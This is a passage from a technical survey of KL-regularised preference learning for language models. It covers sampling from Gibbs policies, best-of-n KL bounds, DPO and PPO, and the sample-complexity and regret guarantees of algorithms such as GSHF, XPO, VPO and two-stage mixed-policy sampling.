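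Simply passing samples along the chain would still take about 22,000 original responses for each final one. A proposal for the last step must already have passed the ten steps before it, and the 11 acceptance rates again multiply to $e^{-10}$.

The saving comes from training a new model after each step to generate the next step's proposals directly. This requires one training run per step and introduces an error, because each trained model only approximates the intermediate Gibbs policy, while the next round of rejection sampling treats its output as exact.

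In their experiment, Xiong and colleagues used a much shorter chain, with three rounds of DPO at $\eta$ = 2, 3.3 and 10 and 25,000 prompts per round. If typical responses score 1 below the best, a single step from 3.3 to 10 would accept about one proposal in 800, but their sampler kept two of every eight candidates. They also set $\eta$ to 1/3 in the sampler, far below the values in the DPO loss, choosing it from several settings based on performance. The experiment therefore tested a training recipe inspired by the chain, and the acceptance guarantee does not apply to it.

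### Markov chains over whole texts

Xiong and colleagues call their algorithms "Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback" because the algorithms output a Gibbs policy. In statistics, however, "Gibbs sampling" usually means a Markov chain that redraws one coordinate at a time, given the current values of the others. For text, this would mean replacing single tokens while keeping the rest fixed. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue in *QUEST* that this works badly with rewards for whole texts, because single-token changes rarely produce plausible sentences and the chain can get stuck.

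Their own method, designed for machine translation, uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it. It starts from a text written by the model and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a position in the current text $a$ at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the model write a new ending, which gives a new text $a'$.
3. Move to $a'$ with the probability below, and otherwise stay at $a$.

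$$\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{n}{n'}\,e^{\eta(r(a')-r(a))}\Big\}$$

Here $n$ and $n'$ are the lengths of the old and new texts. $Z$ cancels because it appears in the probabilities of both texts. The model's probabilities cancel too, because the texts share their opening and the new ending is sampled from $\pi_0$. At $\eta=10$, if the two texts have equal length, the chain always accepts a higher reward and accepts a drop of 0.1 in reward 37% of the time.

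Since the random position can be the beginning, the chain can reach any text that $\pi_0$ could write, and its distribution converges to the Gibbs policy, but the convergence theorem gives no useful number of steps. The chain has an advantage over rejection sampling when good texts can be built through a series of partial improvements. If the only good response is rare and nothing similar to it has a raised reward, the chain can find it only by chance.

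Faria and colleagues tested the method on English–German and English–Russian translation, mostly with a target proportional to $e^{\eta r}$, without the factor $\pi_0$. The average quality score kept rising as the chains grew longer, whereas drawing more independent samples left the average unchanged. The continued rise suggests that the shorter chains had not reached their target distribution.

### Best-of-n

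Best-of-$n$ sampling takes less computation. It draws $n$ responses from $\pi_0$ and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers call this "rejection sampling" as well, but the result is not a sample from the Gibbs policy. The method uses only the ranking of the responses, and $n$ takes the place of $\eta$.

Its KL divergence from $\pi_0$ follows from a short calculation. Rank all responses by reward, and let $u$ be the share of $\pi_0$'s probability that lies at or below a given response. If every single response is improbable, $u$ is almost uniform between 0 and 1 for one draw. The highest of $n$ draws then has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

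$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=8$ this is 1.20. Many papers used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the KL of best-of-8 is 0.67. In this example the KL cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$ for any $n$, whereas the formula grows without limit. If $\pi_0$ gives no response a probability above $\delta$, the formula overestimates the KL by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for long, varied texts and moderate $n$.

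The KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so best-of-n needs impractically many responses to move far from the original model. Xiong and colleagues cite training runs in which the KL exceeded 25. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach that level.

Best-of-n does well at the distances it can reach. Beirami and colleagues point to later work showing that its trade-off between reward and KL is asymptotically optimal, but it need not be optimal for a given $\eta$. In the three-response example at $\eta=2$, the best choice is $n=3$, which gives the responses probabilities of $(0.125,\,0.387,\,0.488)$, compared with $(0.179,\,0.292,\,0.529)$ under the Gibbs policy.

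### Training a model to do the sampling

All the methods above except the chain with retraining require extra work for every response. Developers usually prefer to do the extra work once, by training a network whose ordinary token-by-token output approximates the Gibbs policy.

In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the current model writes responses, and each response's score is its estimated reward minus its contribution to the KL penalty. Gradient steps then make high-scoring responses more likely. PPO normally also trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well a partly written response will score. This prediction approximates the future value needed for token-by-token sampling. Xiong and colleagues note that the reward model, the critic and the reference model may each be as large as the model being trained, and that PPO is unstable and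 sensitive to implementation details.

DPO needs no critic. It would produce the Gibbs policy of the maximum-likelihood reward if the network could represent every policy and the optimiser found the exact minimum, but real training meets neither condition. Xiong and colleagues also found that the DPO model with the lowest validation loss usually did not earn the highest reward from the large reward model used in place of human judges.

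### Few labels, many samples

The discussion so far takes the reward estimate as given. A learner also has to find responses worth labelling, which can take a lot of computation even when it takes few labels. Foster and colleagues therefore count the number of labels separately from the number of times the algorithm samples a response from a model. They study linear rewards with $d$ features and use numerical ratings instead of comparisons.

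In their results the computational cost depends on how well the original model covers the optimal policy:

$$C=\max_{x,a}\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}.$$

For a single prompt, this maximum is $e^{\eta R}/Z$, which is exactly the expected number of proposals that rejection sampling needs per accepted response. With rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is at most $e^\eta$. (Offline theory uses "coverage" for a requirement on the labelled data. Here it describes what the original model is able to write.)

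Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework needs more computation when the original model has poor coverage. Their proof uses a problem with a single prompt and a hidden good response. The original model gives the hidden response, which has reward 1, with a small probability, and otherwise gives a useless response with reward 0. At $\eta=10$ that probability can be $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, yet the optimal policy gives the hidden response 99% of the time. The learner can only keep drawing samples until the hidden response appears, and then one label is enough to show that it is good.

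The lower bound holds even if the learner can sample from the Gibbs policy of any linear reward. Such samples help only if the chosen reward's weights point roughly towards the true weights, and in high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to the true one. When $d$ is at least $\eta^3$, the learner needs on the order of $\min(C, e^{\eta/2})$ samples, unless it requests labels on a constant fraction of all possible responses. The term $e^{\eta/2}$ is about 150 at $\eta=10$ and 70 billion at $\eta=50$.

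Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is also sufficient. It has two phases:

1. The original model writes many pairs of responses. The algorithm requests labels only for pairs whose difference in features is unlike those it has already collected. The number of such pairs has a limit that depends on $d$ and $\eta$, however many pairs the model writes.
2. The algorithm repeatedly fits a reward, draws a response from a modified Gibbs policy by rejection sampling, and has it labelled alongside a response from $\pi_0$. The modification sets the estimated reward difference to zero wherever the first phase left it too uncertain. This stops a wild estimate from pushing the acceptance rate far below $1/C$.

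For a target error $\varepsilon$ below $1/\eta$, the number of labels is of order $\eta d^2/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on $C$. The number of samples is of order $C\eta^2$ times the square of the number of labels. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for 10,000 labels at $\eta=10$ is $10^{10}C$ samples. Each response from the final policy also takes about $C$ draws from the original model. If the labels are comparisons instead of ratings, the number of labels increases by a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

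Foster and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a better training loss cannot avoid the rejection step. Their result covers algorithms that request labels only for responses drawn from ordinary Gibbs policies of linear rewards, including DPO with an added exploration bonus. Under the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no such algorithm can both use few labels and run in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially in $e^\eta$. The proof encodes a hard logic puzzle in the features, so that finding a useful policy to explore with requires solving the puzzle.

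Working token by token can greatly reduce the computation needed. If the optimal policy at most doubles the probability of any next token, its coverage coefficient per token is at most 2, but the coefficient for a whole text of 100 tokens can be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A second algorithm by Foster and colleagues depends on the per-token coefficient instead of the whole-text one. It requires the optimal policy to have a linear token-by-token form, which a linear reward does not ensure. The other factors in its bound are much worse, and Foster and colleagues regard the algorithm as a proof of concept.

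### What sampling error adds to regret

Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact Gibbs policy of the estimated reward and $\tilde\pi$ the distribution that the sampler really produces. Applying the loss identity to $\tilde\pi$ gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{wrong reward}}+\underbrace{\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\|\hat\pi)}_{\text{wrong sampler}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[\Delta]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta]}_{\text{interaction}},$$

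where $\Delta$ is the error in the estimated reward. The regret theorems bound only the loss from the wrong reward.

If a sampler has a fixed error, regret grows in proportion to $T$, however many labels the learner collects. In the three-response example, best-of-3 loses about 0.012 per round even when the true reward is known. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is 124, while $\log T$ is about 9.

Regret stays logarithmic if the sampler's KL divergence from $\hat\pi$ in round $t$ shrinks like $1/t$, because these terms add up to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. If the reward errors also shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, then the interaction term shrinks like $1/t$ by Pinsker's inequality.

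Rejection sampling can meet this condition. Foster and colleagues analyse a version that estimates $Z$ from samples and stops after at most $N$ attempts. If it fails with probability at most $\delta$, its KL divergence from the target is at most $4(\eta R_{\max}+\log N)\delta$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the estimated rewards. This error is nearly proportional to $\delta$, while the number of draws grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. Setting $\delta=1/T$ therefore keeps the sampling error's direct contribution to total regret almost constant.

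This guarantee can require a lot of computation. With a coverage coefficient of 1,000 and $\delta=10^{-4}$, it allows up to 340,000 draws per response. Reducing $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$ raises this limit by only 43%.

PPO and DPO have no comparable guarantee for neural networks. Measuring a trained model's divergence from $\hat\pi$ would require the normalising constant of the estimated reward, so developers cannot easily check how much regret the sampler adds.

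## The first algorithms with guarantees

In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues published the first algorithms with proven guarantees for the KL-regularised objective, under the name Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF). The offline version lowers its reward estimates where data are sparse. The online version collects comparisons of the responses whose rewards are most uncertain. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in May 2024, introduced XPO, an algorithm that explores by adding one term to the DPO loss. All these guarantees require a number of comparisons that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. That remained the best known rate until November 2024, when Zhao and colleagues proved a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ for original models with good coverage.

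### Measuring what the data leave uncertain

GSHF assumes the linear reward model $r_\theta(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most $B$. A comparison tests the reward only along the difference between two responses' features, $z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i^1)-\phi(x_i,a_i^2)$. The algorithm collects these differences in a matrix

$$\Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i z_i z_i^\top,$$

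where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The length $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ is small for a direction $v$ that many comparisons have tested and large for one that few have. With high probability, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies the following bound for every direction at once:

$$\big|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top v\big|\le\rho\,\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

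With a suitable $\lambda$, the factor $\rho$ is of order $\sqrt d/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma=1/(2+e^B+e^{-B})$ is the slope of the logistic function at $B$, and $\gamma$ shrinks as the range of rewards widens.

Suppose two responses each have their own feature, people compare them 100 times, and $\lambda=1$. The uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is then $0.10\rho$, and 400 comparisons would halve it. The uncertainty about the first response's reward alone is $0.71\rho$, and more comparisons would hardly change it, because the labels contain no information about the absolute level of reward.

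GSHF therefore measures uncertainty relative to a *reference vector* $\nu$, as Zhu and colleagues had done for the problem without a penalty. The usual choice of $\nu$ is the average feature vector of responses from $\pi_0$. If $\pi_0$ always gives the second response in the example, then $\nu$ is that response's feature vector, so the second response has no uncertainty and the first has $0.10\rho$.

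### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

The simpler version of offline GSHF works one response at a time. It lowers each estimated reward by the uncertainty,

$$\tilde r(x,a)=\hat r(x,a)-\rho\,\|\phi(x,a)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

and outputs the Gibbs policy of $\tilde r$. The alternative makes a single deduction for the policy as a whole. It chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,a)]-\rho\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[\phi(x,a)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

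For the response-level version, Xiong and colleagues prove that the output $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability and for any policy $\pi$ in the class,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\|\phi(x,a)-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

The policy-level version has the bound $2\rho\,\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[\phi(x,a)]-\nu\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Both bounds depend on how well the data cover $\pi$, and neither depends on how well they cover $\hat\pi$. The reason is visible in the first step of the response-level proof, which splits the loss exactly:

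$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-\tilde r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\tilde r-r^*]-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\hat\pi).$$

The average over $\hat\pi$ is harder to bound, because $\hat\pi$ favours responses whose rewards are overestimated. With the deduction, $\tilde r$ is too low on every response, apart from a constant that cancels between the two averages, so the average over $\hat\pi$ can no longer add to the loss. The average over $\pi$ is at most twice the deduction.

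The bound gives a number of comparisons if we set $\pi=\pi^*$ and assume that a fixed share of the data tests the direction separating $\pi^*$ from the reference vector. The uncertainty in the policy-level version then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ comparisons. Multiplying by $\rho$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$, so the learner needs about $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons to reach error $\varepsilon$.

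The policy-level bound is never larger than the response-level bound, because averaging the features first lets deviations in opposite directions cancel. If $\nu$ is the average feature vector of $\pi_0$, setting $\pi=\pi_0$ makes the policy-level bound zero, so with high probability the output is at least as good as the original model, however badly the data cover everything else. The response-level bound stays positive here, since single responses differ from their average.

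The response-level version has another weakness when the features also describe the prompt. The vector $\nu$ averages over all prompts, so $\phi(x,a)-\nu$ includes the difference between $x$ and a typical prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt may give no information about this difference. Using a separate reference vector for each prompt would fix this, and the proof would still work.

Even so, the response-level version is easier to use. A developer can subtract the uncertainty from the learned reward and run PPO as usual, or build the deduction into DPO. If $\Gamma(x,a)$ is the amount subtracted, the DPO version adds the margin $\Gamma(x,a_w)-\Gamma(x,a_l)$ to the difference inside the logistic function. When the preferred response is more uncertain, the margin accounts for part of the preference, so training raises that response's probability by less. However, nobody has a formula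 for $\Gamma$ for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues point to a heuristic from other researchers, who trained five reward models and subtracted the variance of their scores from the average.

### A second policy that looks for information

An offline learner can only distrust the responses its data do not cover, whereas an online learner can have people compare them. Online GSHF works in batches of $m$ prompts, since retraining a language model after every label would be impractical. Each batch has four steps:

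1. The algorithm fits the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
2. The *main policy* $\pi_t^1$ is the Gibbs policy of this estimate, with no bonus or deduction.
3. A second policy $\pi_t^2$, the *enhancer*, maximises the uncertainty about how its reward differs from the main policy's, within a KL limit.
4. For each prompt, both policies write a response and a person picks the better one.

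The guarantee covers only the main policy, which leaves the enhancer free to choose responses for the information they bring. A policy $\pi'$ satisfies the KL limit if

$$\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_t^1)\;\le\;\rho\,\|\phi(\pi')-\phi(\pi_t^1)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\phi(\pi)$ stands for a policy's average features and both sides are averages over the prompts. Xiong and colleagues describe the left side as how far the enhancer goes and the right side as how much information it can gain. The loss identity gives the limit a more exact meaning. If the current estimate were correct, $\pi'$ would fall short of the main policy by exactly the left side. The right side is the most by which the estimate could be wrong about the difference between them. The limit therefore admits every policy that might still be as good as the main policy, given the data.

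With high probability, the true optimum $\pi^*$ is one of these policies. The enhancer is the policy in the set with the greatest uncertainty relative to the main policy, so its uncertainty is at least as large as that of $\pi^*$. If the enhancer's uncertainty is small, the estimated difference between $\pi^*$ and the main policy is also accurate, and the main policy must be close to optimal. If the enhancer's uncertainty is large, the next batch of comparisons tests a direction that earlier batches missed.

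This can't continue for long with $d$ features, because each informative batch increases $\Sigma$ in the direction it tested. Xiong and colleagues take the number of batches to be the smallest $T$ above 1 with $T\ge d\log T$, which is roughly $d\log d$. At least one of these batches then has an uncertainty below a fixed constant. Here they divide the sum in $\Sigma$ by the batch size $m$, which reduces $\rho$ to about $\sqrt{d/(\gamma^2m)}$. Setting $m=d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ makes this equal to $\varepsilon$, so the main policy of that batch is within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The total is about $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

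Even with modest settings of $d=100$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 260,000 comparisons per batch and 648 batches, or 168 million comparisons in total, before constant factors. Meta, by contrast, collected about 1.4 million new comparisons for Llama 2. Still, the theorem shows that the number of comparisons is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ and that the learner can start with no data.

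The guarantee is only that some batch produces a good main policy. Xiong and colleagues pick the best one with a validation set, but the total does not include that set's labels. A learner could instead pick the batch with the smallest uncertainty, which it can estimate from the features without new labels.

With batches of one prompt, the same approach bounds the main policy's regret by about $d\sqrt T/\gamma$. The regret averaged over both policies has a bound of the same order, because the KL limit prevents the enhancer from being worse than the main policy by more than twice the uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. The averaged bound is useful for a live service, whose users read both responses.

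For a neural network, the enhancer is as hard to build as the offline deduction. Xiong and colleagues list what developers do instead. Anthropic compared responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is to pair the main policy with its own best-of-n responses. These methods make the two responses differ, but they do not choose the differences based on what the reward model has yet to learn.

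### When existing data replace the enhancer

If the learner starts with a good dataset, it can draw the second response from $\pi_0$ instead of using the enhancer. Part of the loss then comes from uncertainty about how the main policy compares with $\pi_0$, which the new comparisons test directly. The rest comes from uncertainty about how $\pi^*$ compares with $\pi_0$, for which the proof relies on the old data.

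Xiong and colleagues express the quality of the old data through a constant $C_{\mathrm{off}}$, which is large when the comparisons say little about the difference between $\pi^*$ and $\pi_0$. If the old and new datasets are about the same size, the number of comparisons needed is of order

$$\frac{d^2+d\,C_{\mathrm{off}}^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

They consider equal sizes realistic because Meta's old and new datasets for Llama 2 were about equal.

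This formula probably understates the value of new data, because the proof uses them only to bound the first part of the loss. As the main policy approaches $\pi^*$, comparisons between it and $\pi_0$ also provide more of the information that the old data were supposed to supply.

Without good data or deliberate exploration, learning can stall. Xie and colleagues show this for online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and refits after each round. Their example has only two responses, and the original model rarely gives the better one. With constant probability, every policy from the first $\frac12e^{\eta/8}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. That is about 260 rounds at $\eta=50$ and 134,000 at $\eta=100$. These values of $\eta$ are plausible, since *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025)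 cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best penalty weights for InstructGPT, which correspond to $\eta$ between 50 and 100. The comparison is loose, because the difficulty depends on $\eta$ times the range of rewards, and InstructGPT's rewards may be on a different scale.

### Optimism inside the DPO loss

XPO explores without calculating any uncertainty. In each round, the current policy writes one response and $\pi_0$ writes the other, $\tilde a_i$. After a person has compared them, the next policy is the one that minimises

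$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde a_i|x_i)+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss summed over all comparisons so far. The first term is new, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. It lowers the probability of responses that $\pi_0$ wrote, which looks like crude repulsion from the original model, but the Gibbs form of the policy gives it a more precise effect.

Every policy $\pi$ is the Gibbs policy of some implied reward $r_\pi$, so $\log\pi=\log\pi_0+\eta r_\pi-\log Z_\pi$. Averaging over the responses of $\pi_0$ and rearranging gives

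$$-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\log\pi]=\tfrac1\eta\log Z_\pi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_\pi]+\text{constant}.$$

If $r_\pi$ were the true reward, $\frac1\eta\log Z_\pi$ would be the best achievable value of $J$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r_\pi]$ would be the value of keeping the original model. Their difference is the improvement implied by $r_\pi$. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one with the largest implied improvement. This is *optimism*, the standard principle for exploration in bandit problems. The learner gets a good policy if the improvement is real, and otherwise the next comparisons help to correct the reward estimate.

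The labels determine how optimistic the implied reward can be. It can rise almost without worsening the fit where there are few comparisons, but even a small increase makes the observed labels much less likely where there are many. GSHF has to compute this difference from $\Sigma$, whereas in XPO it follows from minimising the combined loss.

Suppose that $\pi_0$ gives a common response 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, that their rewards can differ by at most 1, and that $\eta=10$. Until someone compares the two responses, the DPO loss does not depend on their reward difference, so training on it gives no reason to change the policy, and the rare response still appears in only about one draw in a hundred. XPO assumes that the rare response is better by the full 1, and its next policy gives that response 99.6% of the time. People then start comparing it with the common response.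 If it tends to lose, the labels lower its estimated reward.

The guarantee assumes that the policy class contains $\pi^*$ and that the log-ratios between its policies and $\pi_0$ are bounded. With a suitable $\alpha$, XPO needs about

$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds, up to logarithms and a factor exponential in the range of rewards. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is its *coverability*:

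$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,x,\,a}\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)}.$$

Coverability measures how well the best single distribution $\mu$ can cover every policy in the class, and the algorithm doesn't need $\mu$ as an input. In the two-response example, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at most 2, because $\mu$ can give each response half the time. Coverage by $\pi_0$ could be as high as 100, because $\pi_0$ gives the rare response only 1% of the time. For open-ended text, the strength of the guarantee depends on how restricted the class is. If the class included, for every possible text, a policy that always wrote that text, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ would equal the number of texts.

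The bound has no factor like $e^\eta$, so it remains useful when the penalty is weak. Xie and colleagues also obtain a guarantee for reward alone by letting $\eta$ grow with the number of rounds. However, the optimistic term makes optimisation harder because the loss becomes non-convex even for policies with linear features. They expect the minimum to become harder to find as the penalty weakens, but their theorem assumes that the learner finds it every time.

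Two other groups posted similar algorithms in the same week. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) fit the reward using both the likelihood and the best value achievable under that reward. They add this value to the likelihood for optimism in online learning and subtract it for pessimism in offline learning. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's online guarantee covers only linear rewards and depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

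The choice of the second response matters too. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan test it on a problem with three responses, one with reward 1 and two with reward 0. VPO measures its predicted improvement against a fixed policy, which in this problem mostly gives the good response. VPO then favours the two bad responses, because it is uncertain how they compare with the good one. But it keeps comparing the bad responses with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, it falls short by at least 1/2 in every round after the first, up to round $\frac12e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the largest reward allowed. For $\eta R=10$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

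XPO avoids this failure by both measuring the promise against $\pi_0$ and drawing the second response from $\pi_0$. Li and Yan show that this sampling rule has a weakness when $\pi_0$ mostly gives very poor responses, because almost any alternative beats them and the labels then give little information about which alternative is best.

### Where the proofs lose the faster rate

The exact split of the loss in the offline proof also holds online, with the plain reward estimate in place of the lowered one. Xiong and colleagues keep its last term, $-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$, in the statements of their theorems but never use it to improve the rate. Using it takes one more line. Suppose that every reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, and let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ give to any set of responses. The error's averages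 under the two policies then differ by at most $2\varepsilon\tau$, and by Pinsker's inequality the KL term subtracts at least $2\tau^2/\eta$. Hence

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2\varepsilon\tau-\tfrac2\eta\tau^2\;\le\;\tfrac\eta2\varepsilon^2,$$

where the last step takes the worst possible $\tau$. This is the squared bound that follows from the variance formula. Without the KL term, nothing in the inequality prevents $\tau$ from being as large as 1, and the bound becomes $2\varepsilon$.

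In the same way, the offline analysis bounds the loss using the reward error rather than its square. Zhao and colleagues (2024) write out the steps for data that come from $\pi_0$. The argument drops the KL terms, then bounds the loss by a coverage constant $C$ times the average absolute reward error under $\pi_0$. The average squared error is of order $1/n$, so the average absolute error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and the learner needs about $C^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

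In the online analysis, the loss in round $t$ is at most $\rho u_t$, where $u_t$ measures the uncertainty about the responses in that round. Because informative comparisons are limited, the sum of the $u_t^2$ is at most of order $d\log T$. But the regret bound depends on the sum of the $u_t$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can be as large as $\sqrt{Td\log T}$. If $u_t=1/\sqrt t$, for example, then over 10,000 rounds the squares add up to about 10, while the $u_t$ add up to nearly 200. Bounding each round's loss by $u_t^2$ would therefore give logarithmic regret.

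XPO's analysis decomposes the loss exactly, with no separate KL term to drop, although Zhao and colleagues (2025) say that it neglects the KL term as well. The slow rate comes instead from the next step, which bounds the average error under the current policy using squared errors on past data. The bound is a sum of two terms, one proportional to $\alpha C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and the other to the past squared errors divided by $\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ increases the first term and reduces the second. The best balance makes $\alpha$ shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, and the average loss shrinks at the same rate.

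Xie and colleagues wrote that tighter bounds should be possible when the penalty is strong, citing 2023 work by Tiapkin and colleagues, who had proved $1/\varepsilon$ rates for a related problem with numerical rewards. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (June 2026) could draw on several earlier papers for the step that turns first-order errors into second-order ones. An online learner needs more than the one-line argument above, which requires small errors on every response, including those nobody has compared yet.

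## From square-root to logarithmic regret

The squared bound on the loss is useful only if the reward errors are small on the responses that matter, and a learner may have few labels for some of those. In November 2024, Heyang Zhao, Chenlu Ye, Quanquan Gu and Tong Zhang showed that two rounds of data collection are enough to solve this problem if the original model covers the possible responses well. In February 2025, they and Wei Xiong replaced the coverage assumption with an uncertainty bonus, which gave the first logarithmic regret bound for the KL-regularised objective in the ordinary online setting.

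### Two rounds of labels

The method of November 2024, *two-stage mixed-policy sampling*, is simplest to describe with numerical ratings:

1. The original model $\pi_0$ writes $m$ responses to random prompts. People rate them, and the learner fits a first reward estimate by least squares.
2. The Gibbs policy of this estimate, $\pi_{\text{mid}}$, writes $n$ more responses, and people rate those too.
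3. The learner refits the reward to all $m+n$ ratings and outputs the Gibbs policy of the result.

The coefficient $D$ measures how much can be learned about every other response from ratings of $\pi_0$'s responses. For any two candidate reward functions, the squared difference between their rewards for any response that $\pi_0$ can give is at most $D^2$ times the average squared difference over $\pi_0$'s responses, and $D^2$ is the smallest number for which this always holds. If there is one prompt and the rewards of different responses are unrelated, a response that $\pi_0$ gives once in 1,000 draws makes $D^2$ at least 1,000. If the reward is linear in a set of features, ratings of common responses also help predict the rewards of rare ones. $D^2$ is then at least the number of features, and is close to that number if $\pi_0$ covers the feature space evenly.

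Up to constants, and for rewards on a fixed scale, the two stages need

$$m\approx\eta^2D^2\log N\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\approx\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\log N$$

ratings. After $m$ ratings, the average squared error over $\pi_0$'s responses is about $\log N/m$, so the squared error on any single response is at most about $D^2\log N/m$. The first stage is long enough to push this below $1/\eta^2$, which means that no reward error exceeds $1/\eta$.

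Errors of this size cannot move a Gibbs policy far, because the policy depends on the reward multiplied by $\eta$. If two reward functions differ by at most $2/\eta$ everywhere, their Gibbs policies give any response probabilities within a factor of $e^4\approx55$ of each other. The squared-error bound averages over $\pi_\gamma$, a policy that the learner cannot sample from. After the first stage, however, $\pi_\gamma$ and $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ are within this factor, and the learner can sample from $\pi_{\text{mid}}$. Hence

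$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]\;\le\;e^4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mid}}}[\Delta^2],$$

and the last average is of order $\log N/n$. Setting $n$ to about $\eta\log N/\varepsilon$ brings the loss down to order $\varepsilon$.

A learner that took all its responses from $\pi_0$ would need about $\eta D^2\log N/\varepsilon$ ratings, because converting an average error under $\pi_0$ into one under $\pi_\gamma$ introduces a factor of $D^2$ at every level of accuracy. In the two-stage method, $D^2$ affects only the first stage, where the target error is $1/\eta$. This target does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so coverage adds a fixed number of ratings instead of multiplying the total.

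For example, let $\eta=10$, $D^2=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$. Ignoring the common factor $\log N$, sampling only from $\pi_0$ takes 10 million ratings, while the two-stage method takes 100,000 in the first stage and 10,000 in the second. Even if the second stage needs the full factor of 55, the total is about 650,000.

The comparison version draws both responses in each pair from the same policy, $\pi_0$ in the first stage and $\pi_{\text{mid}}$ in the second, and fits the reward by maximum likelihood. Both $m$ and $n$ grow by a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward, because the outcome of a comparison between two very unequal responses is almost certain and so carries little information. With rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 2.7.

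Much of the method's practical appeal is that a developer trains only one intermediate model, collects labels twice and needs no uncertainty bonus. In a simulation with five possible responses, Zhao and colleagues split the samples equally between the two stages and compared this with drawing the same number from $\pi_0$ alone. The two-stage learner got much closer to the optimum. But $\pi_0$ was uniform over the five responses, which guaranteed good coverage. For a language model, the learner needs $D$ to decide when the first stage is long enough, but $D$ is hard to estimate because it is a worst case over all responses and all pairs of candidate rewards.

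The additive form also depends on the definition of coverage. Zhao and colleagues tried an alternative definition, the largest factor by which a policy near $\pi_0$ can raise the probability of a response. Under that definition, their bound multiplies $\eta/\varepsilon$ by the coverage coefficient, and they left open whether an additive version exists.

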